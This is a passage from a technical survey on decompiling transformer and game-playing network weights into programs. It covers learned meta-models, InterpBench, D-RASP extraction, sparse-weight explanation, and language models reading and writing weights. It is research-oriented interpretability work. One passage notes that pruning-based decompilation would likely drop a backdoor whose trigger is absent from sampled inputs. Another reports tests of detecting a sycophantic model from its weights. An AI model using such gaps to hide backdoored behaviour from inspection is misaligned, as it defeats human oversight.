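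The thesis gives two totals for the compressed set, and the range in the table covers both. For the distilled set it gives a total of 5,000 hours and a time of 10 minutes per network. These cannot both be right, because 5,000 hours across 71,000 networks is about 4 minutes each, and 10 minutes each would have taken nearly 12,000 hours. Either time is much shorter than the roughly two hours per compressed model that Lindner and colleagues needed. Baker cut the training time of a single compressed model from 20 minutes to 4, mostly by lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve.

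He spent less on distillation because the results on compressed weights had disappointed him and he expected distilled weights to be harder.

### Results on the three kinds of weights

| | Compiled | Compressed | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy | 73.04% | 66.38% | 60.18% |
| Programs with all tokens correct | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| At least 90% correct | 13.27% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| At least 80% correct | 32.61% | 16% | 1.0% |
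| At least 70% correct | 58.41% | 38% | 8.4% |
| At least 60% correct | 81.1% | 63% | 43% |
| At least 50% correct | 95.4% | 87% | 88.9% |

Token accuracy falls by about six or seven points at each step, but the share of programs with at least 80% of their tokens correct falls much more steeply. That share was a third for the meta-model for compiled weights and one in a hundred for the one for distilled weights. About four in five distilled programs had between 50% and 70% of their tokens correct.

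Overfitting was the main obstacle. On compressed weights, the validation loss of a meta-model with 377 million parameters rose from the start of training. Baker saw the same pattern with 125 million and 42 million parameters. The overfitting eased only at 10 million, with similar validation accuracy. He then returned to the 377-million version, applied the same noise and 30% dropout as for compiled weights, and cut the learning rate to a tenth, which produced the 66.38% result. He reused these settings for distilled weights, where the meta-model still overfitted.

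Baker's explanation is that training gives every compressed model its own noise. Compiled models share many identical pieces, such as the lookup table for a common function, so a meta-model that recognises a piece in one model can recognise it in others. In compressed models the same piece looks different each time, so the meta-model can memorise individual networks instead of learning what their weights compute. The rotations described above make this worse.

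To get more variety with little compute, Baker trained each compressed model for three more epochs after it converged and saved a copy after each one, which turned 150,000 networks into 600,000. He concluded that the copies were too alike to help. Random rotations could have produced much more varied copies with only a few matrix multiplications each and no training. But they would not have added new programs, and the shortage of programs may have mattered just as much.

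### Why the falling scores are hard to interpret

Baker called the 60.18% score impressive for networks trained from scratch with very few constraints. He took it as evidence that transformers build their computations from basic components that emerge repeatedly from random initializations. If so, a decompiler might also work on networks trained in the usual way. The experiment supports this much less than the score suggests, for several reasons.

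The distilled set has only about a thirteenth as many programs as the compiled one, which could itself lower accuracy. On compiled weights alone, Thurnherr's decompiler reproduced around 15% of programs exactly after a first run on 50,000 examples and up to 30.6% with about 550,000. The meta-model also shrank between Baker's first and second experiments, and its training settings changed. So the drop from 73% to 60% might come from the weights, the data, the meta-model or all three. Training the 377-million-parameter meta-model on 71,000 compiled programs would separate these causes, but Baker does not report doing so. Distilling 900,000 networks instead would take more compute, between 63,000 and 150,000 processor hours at his rates.

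The selection of programs may have the opposite effect. The compressed set contains only programs that compiled quickly and that training reproduced. If these are simpler than average, the later test sets are easier than the first.

Baker also reports no baseline that ignores the weights, and some tokens are easy to guess from the format alone. In both sample programs in the thesis, the results are numbered in order, so the last of a line's five tokens is `v1` in line 1, `v2` in line 2 and so on. The fourth token is "NA" for three of the five operations. A fixed answer could write Select as every operation, "NA" as every fourth token and the line number as every result. If it numbers the last line's result too, it gets 27 of the 75 tokens in the two programs right, or 36%, without attempting the other two slots. A guess tuned to the training data would do better. Two programs are too few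 for an estimate, but a baseline that ignores the weights would clearly score well above zero, and much of the 60% could come from such guesses.

A meta-model can also infer something about a program from the network's shape, without using the weights. The compressed and distilled models have the same numbers of layers, heads and hidden units as the compiled teacher, and Tracr sets those numbers to fit the program. For example, the MLP in the histogram program has more hidden units when the maximum sequence length is larger, because it needs a cut-off between consecutive possible counts. Baker's tokens mark the type of every matrix, and the number of tokens per matrix roughly indicates its size. In ordinary training, a researcher picks the architecture before training starts, so the shape reveals little about the algorithm the network learns. Testing the meta-model on networks with the same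 shapes but random weights would measure how much it can infer from shape alone.

Using a teacher is the largest departure from ordinary training. The student has to reproduce the output of every block, so it computes the teacher's variables in the teacher's order. Baker acknowledges that this is more constrained than conventional training. For example, the previous section described two programs for counting different letters, one direct and one by subtraction. A student distilled from the direct program learns that program because the layer term penalises anything else, whereas a network trained only on the right answers could learn either program or a mixture. The student's blocks therefore match the teacher's components because of the loss, and the match is not evidence of which components emerge when the loss doesn't prescribe them.

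The same constraint makes the labels trustworthy. Without it, a researcher knows which task a network learned but not which program it runs. Bau Lab points to this problem in all work of this kind, because if we already knew the true description of a trained network, we would not need a meta-model to produce it.

Baker proposed a simple improvement but did not test it. A meta-model could train first on the plentiful compiled pairs and then on the scarce compressed or distilled ones. Thurnherr and Riesen, who tested their decompiler only on compiled weights, also suggested continuing its training on compressed models.

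### InterpBench: known circuits in more realistic networks

Gupta and colleagues found a different way to train a network while keeping its algorithm known. Their InterpBench contains 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 are based on RASP programs compiled by Tracr, and 59 of those programs come from Thurnherr and Scheurer's TracrBench. The last transformer has a simplified version of a GPT-2 circuit, found by earlier researchers, that completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name.

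Baker's distillation makes the student copy what each block outputs. Gupta and colleagues instead control what happens when someone tampers with the blocks, using interchange interventions, the swaps of internal values between two runs that the previous section used as a test. They assign each attention head or MLP of the compiled model to a partner in the new network. The training then combines three losses, where *b* is the input of the run under test and *s* the input that supplies the swapped value:

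```
behaviour:    loss(correct output for b,  network(b))
interchange:  loss(compiled model on b with part V taken from s,
                   network on b with V's partner taken from s)
strictness:   loss(correct output for b,
                   network on b with an unassigned part taken from s)
```

The interchange loss comes from an existing method called interchange intervention training. Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss and call the combined method strict interchange intervention training. To explain why the extra loss is necessary, they use the example of a network that computes 3x + 2 with three parts, A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = x, and outputs A + B − C. Only A corresponds to a part of the compiled model.

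| Run on x = 1 | Output | Output if the network were only A |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| A taken from x = 4 | 14 + 1 − 1 = 14 | 14 |
| B taken from x = 4 | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 5 |

The network passes the first two tests, the only ones the older method applies. But B and C still affect the output, and the strictness loss penalises this.

Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until each one passed every swap of both kinds on the validation data. Parts outside the intended circuit often changed the output in networks trained without the strictness loss, but hardly did in networks trained with it.

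The new networks also differ from Baker's in shape. They have up to four attention heads per layer where Tracr usually needs one or two, so some heads have no role in the program. The MLP hidden layers are four times as wide as the residual stream, regardless of what the program requires. The compiled model still determines the number of layers.

Two checks suggest that strictly trained networks are more realistic than Tracr's. Gupta and colleagues plotted the weights of one MLP matrix in three transformers that compute the fraction of "x" tokens. The weights from strict training had nearly the same distribution as those from ordinary training, and Tracr's did not. They also ran ACDC, which searches for the circuit in a network, on all three kinds of transformer and disabled the parts it rejected. The strictly trained networks lost accuracy in a pattern closer to that of ordinary networks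 than Tracr's did.

Other findings limit the claim. When Gupta and colleagues set parts outside the circuit to zero instead of swapping their values, the outputs did change. They note that the known circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate, although many researchers consider this test unreliable. The networks also have very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfect scores. Each network performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition, which makes large models hard to read.

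Training one InterpBench network usually takes between one and eight hours on a graphics card. Training 71,000 of them, as many as Baker distilled, would take a single card between 8 and 65 years. InterpBench can therefore serve as a test set for a decompiler, but its training method is too slow to produce a training set of that size.

### Learned decompilers on trained networks

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on InterpBench. All five look for the parts of a network that matter, but none produces a program. No published study appears to have run a learned decompiler on InterpBench or on any transformer trained in the ordinary way. Huang and colleagues work on ordinary transformers but do not train a decompiler.

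Researchers have used meta-models on ordinary trained weights only to answer much simpler questions, such as whether an image classifier contains a backdoor. The closest work to recovering a program is a small experiment by Bau Lab, which trained recurrent networks with 5,000 parameters to recognise one of two patterns in strings of up to ten letters. One pattern accepts any run of the letter "a", and the other only runs of even length. A meta-model with 3 million parameters was trained to predict from the weights which pattern a network had learned. Its mean squared error was 0.72 after 60,000 networks, 0.08 after 120,000 and 0.008 after 640,000. The meta-model thus needed more than 100,000 examples to choose between two programs, and the labels described only each network's behaviour, not its method.

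Bau Lab also tested its meta-model for image classifiers on a slightly different task. The lab had trained it to name the one class that a classifier recognises, then gave it classifiers that recognise two. Its ten best guesses included at least one of the two classes 56% of the time and both 8.1% of the time, compared with 2% and almost zero by chance. Some of what it learned therefore transferred, but a decompiler would face a much larger shift in going from compiled weights to trained ones.

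InterpBench would allow a direct test of the move from compiled to trained weights. Each of its 85 RASP networks has a compiled twin that runs the same program, so any difference in a decompiler's score between the two versions would come from the network rather than the program. Sun and Toneva used Gupta and colleagues' technique to make 100 variants of each of six programs, with different architectures and weights. A decompiler that recovers the algorithm should return equivalent programs for all 100 variants of a given program.

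Existing decompilers would need some changes first. Thurnherr and Riesen's meta-model accepts matrices of up to about 2,000 weights, but a network with InterpBench's proportions and a 32-dimensional residual stream has MLP matrices of 32 × 128 = 4,096 weights. Baker's meta-model can take a matrix of any size because it splits the weights into chunks, but his distilled networks have no spare attention heads, so it has never had to ignore one.

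## Extracting programs from weights without a trained decompiler

Researchers can also extract a program from a network's weights by calculation, without training a second network to write it. This is easiest when the weights were compiled by Tracr, which builds every model from a small library of known blocks. Huang and colleagues have gone furthest, extracting short programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way, which no published learned decompiler appears to have done.

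### Inverting Tracr by hand

Baker's thesis briefly outlines how to turn compiled weights back into code. The programmer works one block at a time, writing each Map and each predicate as a dictionary from inputs to outputs. SelectorWidth and Aggregate always work the same way, so their code is fixed. The outline and the details of Tracr's construction together give a workable procedure.

Extraction starts with the variables. Each token and each position activates its own direction in the embedding, which identifies `tokens` and `indices`. Each later variable occupies the directions that its block writes to.

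A Map on a one-hot variable is a lookup table stored in an MLP. The programmer turns on one input direction at a time, keeps the constant direction `one` on, and notes which output direction the MLP turns on. For a variable that ranges from 1 to 5, five runs might give this table:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | true | true | false | false | false |

The tests x < 3 and x ≤ 2 both produce this table, so either is a correct answer. A SequenceMap on two such variables takes 25 runs.

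For a Select, the programmer multiplies the head's query and key matrices together, which restores the score matrix that Tracr split in its last step. The part of it that belongs to the two variables might look like this, after dividing by Tracr's factor of 100:

```
          key 1   key 2   key 3
query 1     0       0       0
query 2     1       0       0
query 3     1       1       0
```

A 1 appears wherever the key is smaller than the query, so the predicate is "<". In the histogram program, the same block has 1s only on the diagonal, so the predicate is "==".

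The head also shows how the program uses the selector. BOS scores as high as a selected position in a SelectorWidth head, but only half as high in an Aggregate head. The Aggregate head's `W_OV` matrix shows which variable it averages. Shared MLPs led Baker's meta-model to miss Maps, but they cause little trouble here because each operation writes to its own directions. The programmer can therefore sort the hidden units by where their output goes.

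A learned decompiler adds nothing to an inverse of the compiler for models that Tracr compiled. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler matches the behaviour of 73% of its test programs. A correct inverse should match practically all of them without any training data, and recompiling its output would confirm the result.

The argument for training a decompiler is that it can adapt to other kinds of weights. The inverse works only when each value has its own direction in the residual stream, which is no longer true once the stream is compressed. Baker trained a meta-model on compressed weights, though with lower accuracy.

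### Transformers trained to be convertible

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) train their own networks by gradient descent on a task, constraining the weights during training so that a fixed procedure can translate the finished network into code. They borrow design rules from Tracr, but Baker misreads the paper when he says they decompile Tracr models into Python.

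They call these networks Transformer Programs, and the constraints are as follows:

- Every variable has its own block of *k* directions in the residual stream, one for each value it can take.
- Each attention head reads one variable as its key, one as its query and one as its value, and writes its result to a new block.
- A head's predicate is a table that assigns exactly one key value to each query value.
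- Each position takes its value from a single other position, the nearest match, or from BOS if nothing matches.
- Each MLP reads a fixed, small number of variables, so it amounts to a lookup table. With two inputs of eight values each, the table has 64 rows.

A further type of head adds values up where an ordinary head would average them, which lets the network count.

Gradient descent cannot adjust discrete choices, such as which variable a head reads. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a probability for each option and draw nearly discrete samples that become closer to discrete as training goes on. At the end, they keep the most probable option for each choice. The resulting Python program computes exactly the same function as the network, and a programmer can step through it in a debugger.

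The network in the introductory example has two layers with one head each. Its input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The network has to return the number that followed that letter earlier, so for "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Output of the first head (previous token) | BOS | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

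The second head compares the final "a" with the bottom row, finds a match at position 1 and copies the token there, which is 1. This is an induction head. The network learned it from data and reached perfect accuracy on the test set. The code is more complicated than the algorithm because the first head's predicate lists the positions case by case (for example, position 2 looks at 1 and position 3 looks at 2).

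Friedman and colleagues then trained networks on seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to introduce RASP. Sequences had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks.

| Task | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | abbc → cbba | 99.79% |
| Histogram | abbc → 1221 | 100% |
| Double histogram (how many different letters share this letter's count) | abbc → 2112 | 98.40% |
| Sort | cbab → abbc | 99.83% |
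| Letters in order of frequency | abbc → bac | 75.69% |
| Brackets of one type | Valid, valid so far, or invalid | 99.30% |
| Brackets of two types | The same | 99.09% |

The constraints reduce accuracy. Standard transformers did better on most of these tasks, and the gap widened with longer sequences and larger vocabularies, to more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mainly to difficulties in optimisation, because for many of the tasks a person can write a Transformer Program that is always right, but training fails to find it.

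The constrained network scored higher than a standard transformer on a more realistic task, marking the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.1, against 70.5 for the transformer and 66.2 for always giving a word its most common label. All three scores come from a small setting, with sentences of at most 32 words and a vocabulary of 10,000.

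The programs are also long. The best networks for sorting and reversing used three layers with eight heads each, while Weiss and colleagues needed two layers and one head. One sorting network became about 300 lines of Python, not counting the weights of its final classifier, and much of the code is rules of thumb. For instance, one head attends to a 1 from early positions in the sequence and to a 4 from late ones. A reader may therefore not understand how a network sorts even when the program describes it exactly.

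### Decompiling ordinary transformers to D-RASP

Friedman and colleagues can convert only networks that they trained for the purpose. Huang and colleagues translate small GPT-2-style transformers, trained without constraints, into a variant of RASP called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). D-RASP keeps RASP's basic operations but makes them as flexible as the parts of a trained network. A Select produces real-valued scores from a matrix **A**, an Aggregate takes a softmax over the sum of several selectors, an elementwise operation can be any function, and a "project" operation turns a variable into scores for the next token.

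#### Removing layer normalisation

The translation works only if layer normalisation behaves like a linear operation. Real layer normalisation does not, because it divides each vector by that vector's own standard deviation. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant γ′:

```
real:     (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β
linear:   (x − mean) · γ′ + β
```

The previous section's example, [3, 1, 0, 0], has a standard deviation of about 1.22. If normalisation subtracts the mean and always divides by that value, this vector becomes [1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82], which is correct, but [6, 2, 0, 0] becomes [3.27, 0, −1.63, −1.63], twice the correct result. The assumption of a constant divisor therefore holds only in networks whose answers hardly depend on such differences in size. Huang and colleagues cite 2025 work in which fine-tuning made language models satisfy this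 assumption with little loss of performance, but a program extracted after fine-tuning describes the fine-tuned network rather than the original.

#### From weights to an exact program

Huang and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds exactly, a D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer, and that one can calculate this program directly from the weights. The proof assigns a variable to every route that information can take through the network.

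At the input, the residual stream is the sum of a token part and a position part, E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the embedding matrices. A head's score for a query and a key is a product of two such sums, so it splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a Select. For the token–token term the matrix is

```
A = Eᵀ · Qᵀ · K · E
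```

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. **A** has one row and one column per token, whatever the width of the residual stream. Take the three letters that share two directions in the previous section, with E holding their vectors [1, 0], [−0.50, 0.87] and [−0.50, −0.87], and let Q and K be identity matrices:

```
            key a    key b    key c
query a       1      −0.5     −0.5
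query b     −0.5       1      −0.5
query c     −0.5     −0.5       1
```

Each row's largest entry is on the diagonal, so the head attends most to keys with the same letter as the query. The matrix is easy to recognise as "==", even though no direction in this network stands for a letter. Rotating the residual stream changes E, Q and K, but the changes cancel in the product. Reordering an MLP's hidden units doesn't change the program either, because D-RASP treats the MLP as a function. So the program is largely free of the symmetries that make trained weights a difficult input for a meta-model.

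#### Why the exact program is too long

The exact program is enormous because the number of routes multiplies with every layer. Each head makes a new copy of every variable that exists so far, and each pair of variables needs its own Select. Huang and colleagues give a formula for the length. It also covers splitting each MLP into separate functions of single variables, which doubles the number of variables again. For four heads per layer, it gives:

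| Layers | Variables | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

They shorten the program in three steps.

1. **Pruning.** A trainable gate on each connection decides whether to keep the connection or replace it with a learned constant. Training balances two aims, staying close to the original network's output and keeping few connections. It begins with whole components, continues with single routes, and ends with single query–key terms, so the full program never has to be written out.
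2. **Naming the MLPs.** The method tries to replace each remaining MLP with a function from a small library, such as "pass the input through unchanged" or "keep only the largest entry".
3. **Naming the matrices.** The method replaces each matrix with a standard pattern where it can, such as `k==q` (same value) or `k==q-1` (previous position). It pushes the entries of the other matrices towards zero and whole numbers.

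Huang and colleagues measure match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program's prediction equals the network's at every position that counted in training. They consider decompilation successful if some pruned program reaches 90%, and report the shortest one that does.

#### A recovered program for nested brackets

One network learned strings of brackets nested at most four deep, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. At each position it has to give every symbol that may come next, including the end-of-sequence token, EOS. The recovered program has four lines:

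```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

Line 1 has no selector, so it averages over all tokens so far and returns the share of each symbol. Line 2 turns the shares into a score for each possible next symbol, line 3 passes the scores on unchanged, and line 4 converts each score to a separate yes or no.

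To know whether another bracket may open, the network needs the current depth, which is the number of "a"s minus the number of "b"s. The proportions of "a" and "b" among the brackets do not determine the depth, because "a" and "aa" both consist entirely of opening brackets but have depths of 1 and 2. Proportions among all tokens, including BOS, do determine it. BOS occurs exactly once, so subtracting the proportion of "b" from that of "a" and dividing by the proportion of BOS gives the depth.

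| Input so far | Share of a | Share of b | Share of BOS | Depth | Possible next symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a, EOS |
| BOS a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | a, b |
| BOS a a b | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | a, b |
| BOS a a a a | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 4 | b |
| BOS a b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | a, EOS |

Tracr uses the same trick to count in the histogram program, so gradient descent produced a mechanism here that the compiler's designers built by hand.

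Huang and colleagues inferred the rule in line 2 themselves by looking at the MLP's inputs and outputs, because no library function fitted it. In their published programs, the library replaced only 34% of Selects, 30% of projections and 19% of MLP operations. A person has to inspect the remaining matrices and functions, although most of the matrices have rows and columns with a clear meaning, such as tokens.

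Other programs are equally short. For a one-layer and a four-layer network that find the most frequent letter in a string, the exact programs have 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Both shrank to the same three lines, which compute each letter's share of the string and predict the letter with the largest share. A network that copies strings without repeated tokens contains an induction head, like the Transformer Program above. The sorting network writes out the sorted list one number at a time and attends to numbers slightly larger than the one it has just written.

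#### Where it succeeds and fails

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. According to a conjecture from earlier theoretical work, transformers handle longer inputs than they trained on when a short RASP program solves the task. Huang and colleagues therefore expected to decompile only networks that handled the longer inputs.

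| | Tasks | Best network handles longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, copying and counting upwards | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 |

Among the algorithmic tasks, the failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. No network solved these reliably on long inputs.

The five failures among the formal languages whose networks did generalise are harder to explain. All five networks were 100% accurate on the longest inputs, but replacing their layer normalisation with a constant changed their answers too often. For one of these languages, theory predicts that no suitable short program exists. The method also failed on the language of brackets nested at most three deep, but it worked for depths 2, 4 and 12, so that failure must come from the particular network that training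 produced.

When a network can't be decompiled, Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the network itself, which they think probably relies on tangled heuristics. Their own checks only partly support this. They took six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, and repeated the extraction on short inputs alone. It worked for three of the six, so those three did have a compact description of their behaviour on short inputs, which the original test had missed.

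Success also depends on which network the researchers choose. For each task they trained networks with all 108 combinations of five settings and kept the one that generalised best. When they retrained a chosen design ten times from different random starts, the method decompiled all ten networks for sorting, all ten for finding the most frequent letter, seven for copying, and only one for counting upwards. It also failed to decompile a copying network saved shortly before the end of training, although that network solved 99.9% of short inputs.

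Making a program more readable can also make it match the network less closely. On average, match accuracy stayed at about 95% through the last steps. But for one network that solves three interleaved majority votes, the program's match with the network fell from 92% to 80% of inputs when library functions and patterns replaced the learned ones.

### Explaining sparse weights one at a time

A third approach trains the network so that its weights are easier to read, without requiring it to be a program. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned each model further to isolate the part responsible for a simple task. The remaining parts often had neurons that correspond to natural concepts, joined by a handful of connections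 that a person can follow. Sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether each nonzero weight in a sparse transformer has its own explanation. The researchers built an automatic pipeline around a language model and ran it on a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on the same simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had explanations that held up, while the dense models did much worse.

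Explaining individual weights works on real language data, which D-RASP decompilation has not been tried on. But a list of explained weights is much less like a program than four lines of D-RASP. A reader still has to work out how the weights combine, and a model with ten million nonzero weights would need up to ten million explanations.

### How these methods compare with learned decompilers

| Method | Labelled pairs needed | Guarantee of correctness | Networks it handles | Length of the output |
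|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned decompiler | Hundreds of thousands | None; needs testing afterwards | Compiled, and less accurately compressed and distilled | Up to 15 lines |
| Hand-written inverse | None | Exact, if the programmer gets it right | Compiled only | About the same as the source program |
| Transformer Programs | None | Exact by construction | Only networks trained under the constraints | About 300 lines for sorting |
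| D-RASP | None | Exact before shortening, if layer normalisation is linear; at least 90% match after pruning | Small GPT-2-style networks trained on one task | From a few lines to about 20 |
| Explaining sparse weights | None | Automatic checks of each explanation | Networks trained to be sparse | One explanation per nonzero weight |

The learned approach's biggest drawback is that it needs labelled pairs, which nobody has for ordinary trained weights. But once trained, a meta-model can process a new network in one pass. D-RASP decompilation has to run a new optimisation for every network, with up to 5,000 training steps per stage, and repeat it with many settings to find the shortest adequate program.

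Each line of a D-RASP program comes from a particular layer and head, so a researcher testing the program by swapping internal values knows where in the network to make the swap. Neither learned decompiler provides this information, and match accuracy does not measure this advantage.

Pruning can lose rare behaviour. It deletes whatever has little effect on the sampled inputs, so it would very likely delete a backdoor whose trigger never appears among them, and the pruned program's match accuracy would stay high. The exact program would still contain the backdoor, but it is millions of lines long.

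Line counts also make D-RASP programs look a little simpler than they are. The sorting program has five lines, but one of them refers to a matrix with a row and a column for each of about 150 numbers, or more than 22,000 entries. The matrix is readable only because its entries form a simple pattern. A learned decompiler can use only a fixed list of named functions, so its output is easier to read when it is correct.

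D-RASP decompilation could also supply training data for learned decompilers, which lack examples of trained networks with known programs. The networks it handles well would provide these examples. Huang and colleagues often recovered the same program from networks trained from different random initializations, so each task could supply many examples. But the dataset would contain only networks with short programs, so a meta-model trained on it might write a short program for a network that has none.

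## Asking general language models to decompile weights

A researcher can print a network's weights as text, give them to a general-purpose language model and ask in plain English what the network does. This requires neither the hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs that a learned decompiler needs nor the new optimisation that D-RASP extraction needs for every network.

Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT drew wide attention to this approach with the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published on 2 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. By weight-space programming they mean reading, repairing or writing a network's weights directly from plain-language instructions, without gradient descent. They used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and claimed that language models can do this "natively".

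The post describes eight experiments, four of them about reading. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeats all eight in modified form with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and summarises the original results.

| Question | What Astra could use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Which game does this network play? (four networks) | Weights only | 4 of 4 |
| Which shape does this image generator draw? (three networks) | Weights only | 3 of 3, though Astra drew the filled shapes as outlines |
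| Which language did this small language model learn, and which heads copy earlier text? (three models) | The middle layers, and Python | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts; all copying heads found |
| Which of two language models flatters its users? (three pairs) | Weights and Python | 0 of 4 attempts |
| The same question | Also attention patterns on prompts that Astra wrote | 3 of 3 pairs |

In one of the writing experiments, Astra received the rules and source code of a miniature version of the game Breakout. It returned all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the game in a single reply and without tools. The network scored 517, compared with 25 for a network of the same shape trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

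Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) began checking these claims at the Alan Turing Institute the day after the post appeared, and gave themselves three days. Most of the results in their paper, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, come from one to five runs per model and task. Astra and Opus 5.5, the main models under test, wrote most of the study's code, which nobody has independently reviewed. The researchers also note that the PPO baseline was probably weak, since an earlier study reports a score of about 679 on the same game with tuned settings.

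### Decompiling a network that Astra wrote

The replication first had Astra write new Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. To find out whether Astra was recalling a network from its training data, Goworek and colleagues also asked it for networks for two versions of the game they had invented, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. These networks averaged 515 on both versions, while the network for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them.

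They then asked two agents, one running on Opus 5.5 and one on Astra, to translate one of Astra's Breakout networks into Python. Each agent worked alone in its own folder, with the weights, the architecture, the game's rules and source code, and a description of the inputs and outputs. It could calculate with the weights in Python, but was told not to run the network or any of its layers on an input, or to simulate the game. Nothing enforced these restrictions, but another agent later checked and found no violations. Opus 5.5 finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four.

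The network's input is the board, a 10 × 10 grid with six kinds of object, which makes 600 numbers that are each 0 or 1. Two hidden layers of 32 units lead to six possible actions. Both agents found the same strategy in the weights:

1. Two units in the first layer track which way the ball is moving.
2. Four units in the first layer predict the column where the ball will land, allowing for bounces off the side walls.
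3. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

The bounces matter because the paddle may have to move away from where the ball seems to be heading. Suppose the columns run from 0 to 9 and the ball is in column 7, moving one column to the right with each row it falls. If it turns back as soon as it reaches column 9, it will pass through columns 8, 9 and 8 and land four rows down in column 7, instead of column 11, where it would have landed without the wall.

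Neither agent found any connection to the bricks. The network ignores them and only returns the ball.

Both Python programs were functionally equivalent to the network on every tested input, choosing the same move in all 49,189 game states. Over 1,000 games they averaged 502.9, the same as the network. The agents' account of the units also matches the design Astra described when it wrote the network, which is some evidence that the agents recovered the network's method as well as its outputs. However, nobody tested the account by swapping internal values.

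Both models still produced programs that reproduced the network's outputs when Goworek and colleagues told them nothing about the game. The models worked out that the inputs form a 10 × 10 grid, but they used more tokens. Opus 5.5 used about 46,000, up from 37,000, and Astra used about 21,000, up from 9,000.

The same two models also decompiled Breakout networks written by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 336, 14 and 1. The recovered programs again matched the networks in every tested state, including when the networks made mistakes. This is good evidence that the agents read the weights, because an agent that just wrote a sensible Breakout program would have scored more than 1.

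### Why written networks resemble compiled ones

These results are less surprising given what the weights look like. In the Breakout network from the MIT post, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero, and only 6 of the 32 first-layer units do anything. Goworek and colleagues compared networks written by language models with one trained by PPO.

| | Written by Astra | Written by Opus 5.5 | Trained by PPO |
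|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights in use | 4% | 6% | Nearly all |
| Median size of a weight | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | 108 | Below 9 |

Large weights make smooth units act like switches. Suppose a unit reads two cells of the board and applies tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With weights of 0.08, it outputs 0.08 if one cell is occupied and 0.16 if both are, so later layers receive a value that depends on how many cells are occupied. With weights of 200, it outputs 1 in both cases, and a programmer can replace it with "if either cell is occupied". Tracr uses the same trick when it multiplies attention scores by 100.

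The size of the weights also determines how exact the translation can be. Astra's decision units have weights of 200 to 1,000 and always switch fully on or off, so its programs match the network even on boards that could never occur in a game. Opus 5.5's decision units have weights of ±3, so its network can be turned into exact rules only for boards that occur in real games.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found the same pattern for unpublished games and suggests that a language model first derives a symbolic solution and then expresses it in weights. The paper also used written weights to rebuild 21 transformers that Singh and colleagues had released for language tasks. In the rebuilt models, 99% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

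Writing weights works much less well when there is no program to express. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its three networks averaged 50% accuracy, while comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82% and ordinary training gave 96.7%.

So the Breakout decompilation is closer to inverting Tracr than to interpreting a trained network. It is still harder than inverting Tracr, because Astra does not build from a fixed library of blocks, so nobody could have written an inverse in advance. The agents had to work out what each unit was for, but there was a short program behind the network, and the sparse weights made it easy to see.

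### Reading trained networks

Goworek and colleagues do not report trying to turn a trained network into Python. In their tests on trained networks, the language model has to give a name or a description, which is much easier than writing a program.

Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game for the post's four game-playing networks in 12 of 12 attempts. Both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so the answers did depend on the weights. However, much of the information is in the first layer and needs little interpretation. Each input stands for one kind of object in one cell of the board, and 32 weights lead out of it. Their combined size shows how strongly the network responds to that cell:

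```
size of a cell = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)
```

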